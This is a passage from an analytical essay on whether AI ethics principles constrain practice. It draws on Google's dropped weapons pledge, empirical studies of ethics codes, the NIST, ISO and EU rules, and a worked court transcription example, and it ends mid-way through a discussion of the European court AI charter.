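A company can drop even a principle that is clear and has internal support. When Google published its AI principles in 2018, it called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. Most were broad, such as being socially beneficial. But the document also listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

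Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align the technology with user goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. International law, which had been a limit on what Google would build, became one of several things that the company's oversight should take into account.

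James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organizations build on, that the G7 and other bodies had published common frameworks, and that Google had learned more about the risks. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". Google would now assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and consider whether the work needs custom development or uses widely available technology.

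These are serious reasons. A general-purpose model has no principal purpose, so the old wording about weapons fits it poorly. Someone who thinks democracies need AI for their defense could favor the change on ethical grounds. An organization that could never revise its principles could not correct mistakes in them.

But Google needed nobody's permission to replace its list of exclusions with its own weighing of costs and benefits, and Anthropic could likewise rewrite its commitment to pause. The weapons pledge was among the most precise parts of Google's 2018 document, and Google dropped it anyway. Its precision may even have made it more likely to be dropped, since a vague principle rarely prevents a company from taking a contract.

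In April 2026 Google announced a large deal to supply AI for classified work at the Pentagon, Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles. That may well be true, because the current principles do not rule out weapons.

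Several employees objected, with little effect. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who also resigned, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon does with its AI. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by Turner, another former employee, describes his attempt to stop the deal from inside and recalls Hassabis insisting that the principles "haven't changed". Hassabis may have meant that they hadn't changed since the rewrite, because Google (2026) describes them as "updated last year".

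Competition probably played a part. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the US Department of War named eight companies that have agreements for AI on classified networks. If Google had refused, the Pentagon could have turned to the other seven.

The 2018 list might not have blocked the contract, because the old principles allowed some military work and, like the new ones, distinguished general-purpose tools from custom ones. But the rewrite is also evidence against the view that principles never matter. If the pledge had no influence on Google's decisions, the company had little reason to attract criticism by deleting it. More likely, the pledge restricted what Google could sell, or Google expected it to, and it survived for more than six years because keeping it required Google to give up little.

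### When everyone shares the goal

Research on technology companies is inherently limited because one can always blame profit when a principle fails. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) instead studied a field whose members broadly share a moral purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people from police work, charities, research and business who design, study or govern AI systems that help fight human trafficking. The participants' ethical concerns still did not make it into the finished systems.

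Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace a concern through four moments. In perception, someone recognizes it as a problem. In judgment, they weigh it against other aims. In situated action, they try to act on it with the power and resources they have. In socio-technical materialization, the response becomes part of the software or the organization's routines, and either lasts or doesn't. The table gives an example of a concern lost at each moment, with an assessment of whether a veto for ethics staff, the obvious remedy if authority is the problem, would have prevented the loss.

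| Moment | How the concern was lost | Would a veto have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | An investigator who searches visa, travel and financial records for patterns had almost nothing to say about racial profiling | Only if someone else had noticed the risk |
| Judgment | An investigator who uses dark-web data put finding exploitation ahead of privacy | Yes, but by imposing one sincere view on another |
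| Situated action | The developer of a forced-labor risk tool wanted to work alongside its users but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so | No, because the developer needed resources |
| Materialization | Tools fell out of use after the staff responsible for them left | No, because the tools needed upkeep |

Participants disagreed most sharply about whether a system should be able to trace people. One worked on a chatbot for possible trafficking victims and assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and includes a quick-exit button. The dark-web investigator relies on such traces to find victims. Both want to end trafficking, and both could sign a charter that endorses privacy. Their disagreement seems to come from their professions' different ideas of what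 helping a victim involves, and explaining it does not require a launch date or a revenue target.

A principle can therefore fail even when incentives don't work against it. This weakens the incentive explanation, which suggests that committed people with enough power would mostly apply principles correctly. It also supports part of the argument about wording, since the participants used the same words for different things.

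But the study's findings are still consistent with much of the incentive explanation. A participant who sells supply-chain software said that most companies "don't care" about forced labor until investors press them, and that revenue has to come first. Another, who advises charities, said that the real customer of a non-profit project is its donor. These people shared a goal but still had to please whoever paid them, so the field is not a clean test of what happens without incentives.

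Authority and resources also mattered in the successes. A researcher at an international organization could refuse to give victims' records to the police because the researcher's unit had a mandate to protect victims. The developers of a screening tool for workers left out photographs that frontline staff wanted, after deciding that the risk of harm was too great. A member of that team credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute for the team's fieldwork and repeated redesigns.

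The study had only 14 participants, chosen for their variety, so it cannot show how often concerns disappear at each moment. It also relies on participants' accounts of their own work and includes no survivors of trafficking.

Its most useful lesson is that an official with a veto can stop only what someone has brought to their attention, and by then the developers have already chosen the data, the categories and the problem to solve. Do-Ngoc and Carmel would therefore involve affected people from the start, pay for their continued involvement, and have developers record which concerns they rejected and why. They add that consultation risks becoming another form of ethics washing unless what people say influences the decisions.

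## The views that principles can bind, through procedures or through later law

The anti-trafficking projects left some ethical concerns unaddressed because nobody had the time, the method or the responsibility to act on them. Some defenders of principles are more hopeful because organizations can create methods and assign responsibility. Others expect legislators to turn some principles into law, so they aren't surprised that principles have little force until then.

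### The case for operationalization

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) argues that AI ethics had concentrated on the "what" and neglected the "how". The published principles gave developers little help in their daily work. In a survey the paper cites, 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. Morley and colleagues still consider the principles necessary, because people can evaluate a product against a shared list.

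They drew a grid of five principles against seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release, and reviewed 425 sources for tools to fill it. Following the European Union's expert group on AI, they also turned each principle into requirements. Non-maleficence, for example, became a list including protection against attack, a fallback plan, and evidence that the system classifies correctly. A buyer can request an item such as a fallback plan from a vendor more easily than non-maleficence itself.

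The tools covered the grid unevenly. Developers had the most choice among tools for explaining a model's outputs during testing, probably because explanation looked like a problem that mathematics could solve. But many of these tools produced statistics that didn't meaningfully explain the outputs to the people affected. Almost all the tools for doing good were meant for the planning stages. Researchers had apparently built what was easiest to build, so a developer could use many tools and still neglect some principles.

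In *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six. Only 13% of those surveyed had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, at about 20% and 24%. Only 6% had used an outside ethics audit. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

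The researchers propose building ethics questions into the software that teams already use to track their work, so that ethics review becomes as routine as code review. The comparison is a good one because, at many companies, a programmer can't add a change to the product until a colleague has approved it, and this works whether or not either of them cares deeply about quality. A similar step for ethics would make review depend less on how persuasive or brave the ethics staff are.

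The survey supports this proposal less strongly than it first appears to. It was small, and the researchers distributed it through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people interested in ethics. Even so, most respondents did not pick design specifications as something they would find useful. Morley and colleagues also conclude that the law is the main motivation for practitioners, because only a legal duty seems to justify the extra cost. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues something similar.

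Supporters of operationalization also disagree about what a procedure should do. Morley and colleagues oppose fixed rules because developers would tick the boxes and stop thinking. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they prefer tools that prompt discussion between people with opposing views. But several of their interviewees said they would rather have enforceable standards. A discussion can adapt to the case, but a team under deadline can hold it and then launch the product anyway. An enforceable standard is cruder, but a manager who ignores it has to do so openly.

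An impact assessment is meant to combine the two. It is a structured review, done before deployment, of whom a system may harm and how. *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Gupta, 2021) summarizes a proposal by Schiff, Rakova and colleagues for assessments that involve affected people and measure effects instead of only speculating about them. Schiff and colleagues attribute the gap between principles and practice to several causes, including missing guidance, misaligned incentives, and responsibility spread so widely that nobody acts. A better assessment form would not fix the incentives or the spread of responsibility.

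### What the NIST and ISO frameworks leave open

The best-known procedures for AI come from standards bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes that an organization should try to achieve, grouped into four functions.

| Function | One of its outcomes | What the organization still has to settle |
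| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern: policies and roles | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | What happens to an executive who ignores a warning |
| Map: purpose and context | The organization determines and documents how much risk it will tolerate | How much that is |
| Measure: tests and monitoring | The organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results | Which measure of fairness to use, and which results count as a failure |
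| Manage: acting on the results | Someone determines whether deployment should proceed | Who decides, and which findings oblige them to refuse |

In the earlier example, the risk tool's false positive rates for the two groups differed by 30 percentage points. A court could measure and record that gap, keep using the tool, and still achieve the fairness outcome. Under another outcome, remaining risk should not exceed the organization's tolerance, but the court sets that tolerance.

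NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and tells organizations to define a reasonable tolerance where no guideline exists. NIST adds that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game a measure or use it for purposes it doesn't suit. These are good reasons not to impose the same risk tolerance on hospitals, banks and courts. But an organization that adopts the framework has agreed to make certain decisions, and outsiders can't use the framework to show that it decided wrongly.

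That is unlikely to change soon. NIST is revising the framework, but a related draft from August 2026 again leaves the objectives to the user. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft, which gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own tests.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, differs mainly in that an outside auditor can certify that an organization meets it. The organization needs an AI policy, assigned roles, assessments of risks and impacts, internal audits and a process for correcting failures. It also has to justify leaving out any control in the standard's annex. But the certificate covers how the organization manages its AI work. The standard sets no limit on a product's error rate, so a certified vendor could follow all its procedures and still sell a transcription tool that makes too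 many mistakes for a courtroom.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) classifies ISO/IEC 42001 as soft law, meaning norms that no court or regulator can enforce directly. It cites a count of more than 1,400 AI standards from four bodies and warns that overlapping efforts increase the burden of proving compliance. A buyer can give a standard more force by asking for it in a supplier questionnaire or, better, by writing it into the contract.

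### An illustration: a court buys a transcription tool

An organization has to add a lot to a principle before anyone can enforce it. Suppose a court's charter says that AI tools must be of high quality, and the court wants software to transcribe its hearings.

| Stage | What the principle becomes | What someone has decided | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | The word error rate | Quality means getting the words right | Who said them, how quickly the transcript arrives, and how serious each error is |
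| Limit | At most 8% on the court's own recordings, for each group of speakers | How many errors are tolerable, and which groups to test | Groups that nobody listed, and differences within a group |
| Acceptance test | Court staff test the tool before paying, on recordings the vendor has never had | Who runs the test, and on which hearings | Later changes, such as a software update or a noisier courtroom |
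| Contract remedy | The vendor has 30 days to fix a failure, after which the court can cancel without a fee | What a failure costs the vendor | Any remedy for a witness whose words the tool got wrong |
| Off switch | The head of court reporting can suspend the tool the same day | Who can act, and what replaces the tool | Errors that nobody reports to that person |

The word error rate counts the words that the software gets wrong (S), leaves out (D) or adds (I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

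WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a witness says "I did not see the car". If the software drops "the", the error rate for the sentence is 1/6, or about 17%. Dropping "not" would give the same error rate but reverse the testimony. The court could set a stricter limit for negations, names and numbers, but someone would then have to classify the errors by hand.

The decision to set a limit for each group matters even more. Suppose the acceptance test gives these results:

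| Speakers | Words spoken | Errors | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges and lawyers | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4% |
| Witnesses speaking their first language | 15,000 | 900 | 6% |
| Witnesses speaking a second language | 5,000 | 750 | 15% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 4,850 | 4.85% |

The tool easily passes a single limit of 8% for everyone, because judges and lawyers do most of the talking, but it fails when each group has its own limit. The court might then reject it, or use it only in hearings without second-language witnesses. Either way, the principle would have constrained the deployment, but only because someone specified a limit for each group.

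The choice of recordings can also decide whether the tool passes. Suppose the vendor improves the tool and the court tests it again on ten second-language witnesses, who speak 500 words each. The error rate is 6% for nine of them and 35% for the tenth, who sat far from the microphone. The overall rate is 8.9%, or 445 errors in 5,000 words, so the tool fails again. If the court excludes the tenth recording as unrepresentative, the rate falls to 6% and the tool passes. The vendor will argue for excluding it, but witnesses sometimes sit far from microphones. A careful contract would set the rule for excluding recordings before anyone sees the results, and would require more than ten speakers.

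The 8% limit does not follow from the word "quality". The court could sensibly measure its human reporters' error rate on the same recordings and require the software to do at least as well. But some courts keep no written record of minor hearings, and there a transcript with 15% of the words wrong might be better than nothing, as long as nobody treats it as reliable. The NIST framework would prompt the court to test the software in realistic conditions and make someone responsible for switching it off, but the court would have to set the error limit itself.

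Even after all these steps, the limit binds only the vendor. A requirement binds a party if breaching it has a consequence that the party can't waive alone. The vendor can't waive the contract, but the court can decide not to enforce it. If the court has already let its human reporters go, it has no replacement for the software and may well accept 15%. The official with the off switch would be in the same position. The limit would bind the court too only if someone outside the court could enforce it, such as a higher court, a judicial council or a regulator.

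### Principles as an early stage of law

Outside enforcement usually requires law, and some scholars think that soft law often prepares the way for it. Their best recent example is the European Union. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which derived seven requirements from four principles. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, imposes legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties cover several of the same subjects.

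The guidelines called for human oversight and suggested several ways to provide it, such as letting a person intervene in each decision or having one monitor the system as it runs. Article 14 of the Act turns this into a design requirement. A provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which an inspector could easily check.

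The guidelines also asked for technical robustness, including accuracy, resistance to attack and a fallback plan. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use and protect their systems against attacks such as tampering with training data. A provider that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Legislators have postponed the date from which the duties apply.

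The Act did not make all of the guidelines' content binding. It leaves environmental and social well-being mostly to voluntary codes, and its requirement of "appropriate" accuracy is not much more precise than "quality". If Article 15 covered the transcription tool, the vendor would have to state its error rate, but someone would still have to decide whether 8% was good enough. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), which analyzes the Commission's original proposal, predicted that voluntary ethics audits would remain useful alongside the legal checks.

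Soft law can also supply definitions. The AI Act's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). NIST adapted its definition partly from the OECD's 2019 recommendation. A definition can matter more than a principle because it determines which products a law covers.

It is harder to show that the guidelines caused the law. The Commission appointed the expert group and also proposed the Act, so it might have legislated on oversight and robustness anyway. The Act's enforcement method, with checks before a product goes on sale and market surveillance afterward, comes from EU product safety law. The guidelines probably influenced which subjects the Act covers more than how it is enforced.

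American rules on medical and behavioral research are an older example, but they fit the theory less well than they seem to. In 1979, a national commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles. Each has a counterpart in the rules the health department revised in 1981, which more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted in a common form in 1991.

| Belmont principle | What the rules require |
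| --- | --- |
| Respect for persons | Researchers obtain informed consent, with limited exceptions |
| Beneficence | Risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits |
| Justice | The selection of participants is equitable |

"Reasonable" and "equitable" are vague, but a review board can reject a study, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money. However, the boards came before the principles. In 1974, after the Tuskegee syphilis study became a scandal, Congress passed a law requiring institutions that sought federal health research grants to have review boards. The same law created the commission and required it to identify the principles. The Belmont Report therefore guided boards that could already reject studies, whereas most AI charters have appeared where no such body exists.

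### How rarely soft law comes with enforcement

The EU guidelines and the Belmont Report are well known partly because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens. In a broader survey released in 2021, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programs for AI published between 2001 and 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, their article on the results, counts 158 sets of principles among them, as well as recommendations, standards, certification schemes and a dozen voluntary bans or moratoriums.

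Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that only about 30% of the programs publicly mention any enforcement or implementation mechanism. Even this figure overstates enforcement, because it includes internal measures such as staff training and committees.

More recent documents show a similar weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only 32 recommendations from bodies with the power to enforce them, or 8% of the positive provisions in its sample.

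In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant describes how journals, insurers and courts can enforce soft law. Leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research that ignores agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that doesn't follow guidelines. Once an industry has accepted a set of principles, courts can hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring them. All three work without new legislation, and a company can't escape them by rewriting its own principles.

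But he also gives an example that counts against waiting for law. Around 2006, some people in discussions he joined insisted that only legislation could govern nanotechnology, and 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. He uses this to argue for soft law in the meantime, but it equally suggests that the early stage before legislation can last indefinitely. AI may also be a harder case than stem cells because, as he points out, some AI guidelines ask companies to give up profitable practices such as manipulating their users.

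The survey can't show how often principles become law, because it ends in 2019 and counts only the mechanisms that programs mention in public. A better test would follow its 158 sets of principles and count how many of their provisions legislators later adopted. Even if that number were high, the delay before adoption would still be a problem. More than five years passed between the EU guidelines and the AI Act, and public bodies kept buying AI systems during that time.

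### Four questions that divide the views

The explanations for why principles fail, and the two hopeful views, make different predictions about four matters of fact.

1. Do written principles change what people decide, without help from procedures or penalties? People who think principles shape a profession's culture expect some effect. If vagueness is the main problem, precise principles should work better than loose ones. If incentives are the main problem, neither kind should do much when following it is expensive.
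2. Do procedures change what organizations buy? Morley and colleagues' proposals assume that they can. If authority is what matters, reviews and tests should change purchases mainly where the reviewer can refuse.
3. Do legal duties change deployments? The view of principles as early law depends on this. Organizations might instead respond with compliance theater, which means producing documents that satisfy a rule on paper and leave the deployment as it was.
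4. Can anyone write the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as requirements that a tester could apply? Both hopeful views need the answer to be yes. A court can check a transcript against the recording, but a developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no recording to compare it with.

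## Whether written principles change what people decide

Reading a written principle might be enough to change a person's decision. Researchers can test this by showing a code of ethics to some people and not to others. In the best-known test with software developers, the code had no detectable effect.

### The experiment with the ACM code

The computing association ACM intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it serves that purpose in a study of 63 students and 105 professional developers (*Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version, and could open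 the full text.

Everyone then answered 11 dilemmas, mostly adapted from questions programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange. For each one, they chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Neither the students nor the professionals showed a statistically significant difference on any dilemma.

| Answer | Saw the code (49 people) | Did not see it (56 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
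| Would take company data home on a personal drive | 5 (10%) | 6 (11%) |
| Would write software that evades a test | 21 (43%) | 21 (38%) |
| Gave the most common answer about a duty to report | 35 (71%) | 33 (59%) |

Few people in either group would take the data home, so the code could hardly have reduced that number. There was much more room for improvement on the test-evading software, but the developers who saw the code were, if anything, slightly more willing to write it. On the duty to report, the groups differed by about 12 percentage points, but with so few people, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −6 to +31 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the code does not have a very large effect on decisions, but it could easily have missed an effect that changes one answer in ten.

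The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. A code might have a larger effect at a company that makes no such appeal.

The study also measured what people intended to do, in scenarios with no manager or deadline. That could have hidden some benefits of the code, since an employee might use it as a reason to refuse an order. But participants risked nothing by choosing the ethical answer in a questionnaire, and they had the code at hand while they answered. If the code made little difference under those conditions, it would probably make less difference months later to someone with a launch date.

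Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, said in an announcement by NC State (2018) that they "were unable to find any effect". Hagendorff overstates this result in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, reporting that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that codes do not change how technology professionals behave. Nobody observed the developers' behavior.

A news story may have influenced students more than the code did. The dilemma about test-evading software resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognized the story would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, the researchers did not control which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may differ from the others in other ways.

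### Why 79 studies of business codes disagree

Companies had codes of conduct long before they had AI principles, and researchers have studied those codes much more. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, reviewed 79 empirical studies in 2008. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship between codes and the outcome, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

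The studies disagree partly because they defined codes and success differently. Some researchers studied specific rules, while others studied vaguer statements of values. Some asked whether a code reduced fraud, others whether it improved the company's reputation. Many checked only whether a company had a code and ignored its content, although a code that never mentions diversity, for example, is unlikely to increase it.

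The choice of method also seems to affect the results. Surveys tend to be favorable to codes, especially when they ask people to judge their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with theirs. Studies of students tend to be less favorable. Kaptein and Schwartz suspect this is because many of these studies test for an effect immediately after students have read a code, which is a crude model of how codes shape attitudes.

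Among newer work on technology companies, the ACM experiment resembles the studies that tend to find no effect, although it included professionals. Most research on AI teams relies on the kind of self-report that tends to show success. The review's percentages are also a poor guide to the size of any effect, and a small study can miss a real effect and still count among the 33%.

### What people who build AI report

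Many people who work on AI say they take ethics into account. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. Among those who had developed AI, 24% said they always consider ethics principles in their work and 45% said they often do. About half of the managers said their companies regularly audit AI systems for compliance with ethics.

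People who were more familiar with government initiatives, such as the EU's AI Act, also reported considering ethics more often. On five-point scales, each extra point of familiarity was associated with about a third of a point more in frequency. Learning about the rules may have changed how these people work, or people who already care about ethics may read more about regulation or be more inclined to give the answer that sounds responsible.

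A person's job accounted for 2.9% of the variation in familiarity with the principles, but 15.5% of the variation in how often people said they applied them. So developers, analysts and managers seem to know roughly the same principles but have different opportunities or reasons to use them. Teaching everyone the principles again would probably not remove that difference in use.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, whom ethics staff had described in earlier interviews as the people who decide. They interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management roles, all of whom used generative AI at work or built it into products. The most common practices were those that one person can carry out with little effort.

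| Practice | Share reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking ethics training | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its flaws) | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

The survey contains some of the best evidence in favor of written principles. Respondents were more likely to report each of these practices if their organizations had AI principles, committed leaders, or a policy on generative AI. Principles were most strongly associated with training and least strongly with protecting privacy. Clear incentives were associated with audits and bias tests, but not significantly with protecting privacy or documenting systems, which people can do without much help.

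The most striking figure is for adversarial testing, where the odds are 14.4 times as high if a company has a policy. Smith and colleagues describe this as 14 times more likely, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 4% of people without a policy do such testing, their odds are 4 to 96. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives about 60 to 100, or a probability of 38%. People with a policy would then be roughly nine times as likely to do the testing, which is still a very large difference.

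However, the survey can't show that the documents caused the practices. The same person reported both, and a company that takes AI risk seriously will probably write a policy and pay for testing. Google funded the research, and nobody checked whether the reported tests took place or changed a product.

In the interviews, product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with ethics. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". A principle can go unapplied without anyone rejecting it if ethics staff think product managers decide and product managers think someone else already has.

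### What people were observed to do

Studies of business codes have relied far more on opinions about conduct than on records of it. Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data, such as records of misconduct or share prices. In one of the most elaborate, Mathews checked 485 American manufacturing companies against the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Codes had a slight but not significant effect on illegal behavior. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that the result is hard to interpret, since a company may adopt a code because it fears legal action.

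Six months after Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport introduced a code, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. This is a change in conduct rather than an opinion about one, but damage might have fallen for other reasons, and careful driving is easier to define and count than fairness.

Evidence of this kind is especially rare for AI. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) studied five student projects that had to use RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility even though they used the method only because the project required it. This result supports procedures more than principles. All five projects used the method, so the study had no comparison group.

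Newer evidence comes from the instructions that developers write for AI coding agents, the programs that now write much of the developers' software. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Statements related to ethics appeared in 39% of the files and 62% of the projects. Developers wrote these files in the course of their work, so the evidence doesn't rely on self-reports, the main weakness of a survey.

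These statements are still weak evidence that published principles affect decisions. They mostly concern accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability, and a programmer could ask for reliable code without having read any charter. They also mainly protect a project's developers and maintainers, whereas public AI principles are supposed to protect users and society. Whether the agents follow the instructions remains untested.

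### A code alone and a code with backing

If codes work in some companies but not in others, the reason may be what surrounds them. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, asked 2,390 employees of American organizations how often they had seen various kinds of misconduct in the past 12 months. He then built a statistical model in steps to see how much each factor helped explain the variation in their answers.

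| Factor added | Variation explained so far |
| --- | --- |
| Employee's age, gender, location and rank | 0.5% |
| Whether the organization has a code | 2.4% |
| How often it communicates the code | 5.1% |
| How clear, accessible and useful that communication is | 16.0% |
| How many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| How senior and local managers behave | 30.9% |

Having a code added about two percentage points. Managers added 13, and an employee's local managers mattered more than senior ones. Once the model included all these factors, employees of organizations with a code reported slightly more misconduct than other employees. Perhaps organizations with problems are more likely to adopt a code, or a code helps employees recognize misconduct. Kaptein concluded in the published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), that codes can even be counterproductive.

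The figures probably exaggerate the importance of managers. The same employees rated their managers and reported the misconduct, and one of the questions about managers was whether they would ever authorize unethical conduct. An employee who has seen a manager do so will both rate that manager poorly and report misconduct.

Experiments avoid that problem, and several had similar results. In one that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, participants imagined a boss who told them to sign a false report and destroy the correct figures. Some learned that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. Their decisions differed by only 3% from those of participants whose code did not cover the situation. The experimenters concluded that codes don't really work, but Kaptein and Schwartz think the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code.

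Hegarty and Sims found a clearer effect among 165 business students who had to decide whether to pay kickbacks. Students who received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behavior acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention it. In an exercise by Laczniak and Inderrieden, codes made a difference only when they came with sanctions. Petersen and Krings, who ran experiments on employment discrimination, found that codes are ineffective when managers do not follow them, however detailed the wording. This suggests that making principles more precise would not be enough.

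Training also seems to help. A 1994 study by the Ethics Resource Center found that a code alone worsened employees' views of ethical behavior at work, while a code with training and an ethics office improved them.

Financial companies were among the early adopters of AI principles. Between December 2019 and July 2020, 49 people who worked with AI at 24 financial organizations in 11 countries gave interviews about what helps put such principles into practice. Their answers covered eleven components. Seven were already familiar from research on business codes: communication, management support, training, an ethics office, a way to report problems, enforcement, and measurement. The other four were adequate technical infrastructure, a suitable organizational structure, cooperation between disciplines, and technical processes such as checklists.

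Two-thirds of the organizations had training on their principles, but only about a quarter used audits to track whether people followed them. Just three participants said their organization measured adherence, and none knew of any reward for it. Many expected the usual penalties for deliberate breaches, but about half expected an accidental breach to lead to an investigation and no direct penalty. Bias in a model is usually accidental, so the sanctions that seem to make codes work would rarely apply to it.

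These interviews recorded opinions about what helps, not whether any system changed, and many participants were recruited through the companies' own AI ethics leaders. Together with the older research, they suggest that a code alone has a small effect at best, but can have a larger one when combined with committed managers, training and sanctions. It is less clear how much the code itself contributes, because good managers might prevent much of the same misconduct without it. But sanctions need a rule to enforce, and a written principle could be that rule if it is precise enough to show that an employee broke it.

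## Whether court AI charters change what courts deploy

There is still hardly any evidence that a court has given up or changed a tool because of the AI charter that European courts have had since 2018. Courts ought to be a favorable setting for written principles, since judges apply broad principles for a living. The charter has also been in place long enough to have influenced several rounds of purchases, and it has gained some of the backing that business codes seem to need, starting with a questionnaire for buyers.

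### From five principles to 29 questions

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), part of the Council of Europe, wrote the charter. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The CEPEJ asks courts and developers to follow five principles.

- Respect for fundamental rights: they make sure that the design and use of AI tools are compatible with these rights.
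- Non-discrimination: they prevent tools from creating or intensifying discrimination between individuals or groups.
- Quality and security: they use certified sources and unaltered data, involve several disciplines in building the models, and run them in a secure environment.
- Transparency, impartiality and fairness: they make data processing methods accessible and understandable, and allow outside audits.
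- User control: they keep users informed and in control of their choices.

In a note on the charter's adoption, the CEPEJ (2018) addressed the charter to legal software companies, the public bodies that design and deploy court tools, legislators, and legal professionals. The note encourages regular certification of tools but does not require it, and courts face no penalty for ignoring the charter.

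The one-line versions of the principles leave out a lot. The line on user control, for example, does not mention the people whose cases a court decides, but the charter's explanatory text says that they should know if AI has processed their case, and that they may object and have a court hear it directly. Radu's *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications* describes a 2020 CEPEJ study with similar duties toward defendants. A court that uses AI in reaching a decision should promptly tell the defendant, who should be able to opt out.

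The CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*, adopted in December 2023, is a questionnaire with 29 questions that officials should answer before they buy or build an AI system for courts. Whoever acquires software licenses for a judicial body, or its IT and project managers, is responsible for completing it. They can also have a vendor complete it as part of a bid.

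| Question | What follows from a "no" |
| --- | --- |
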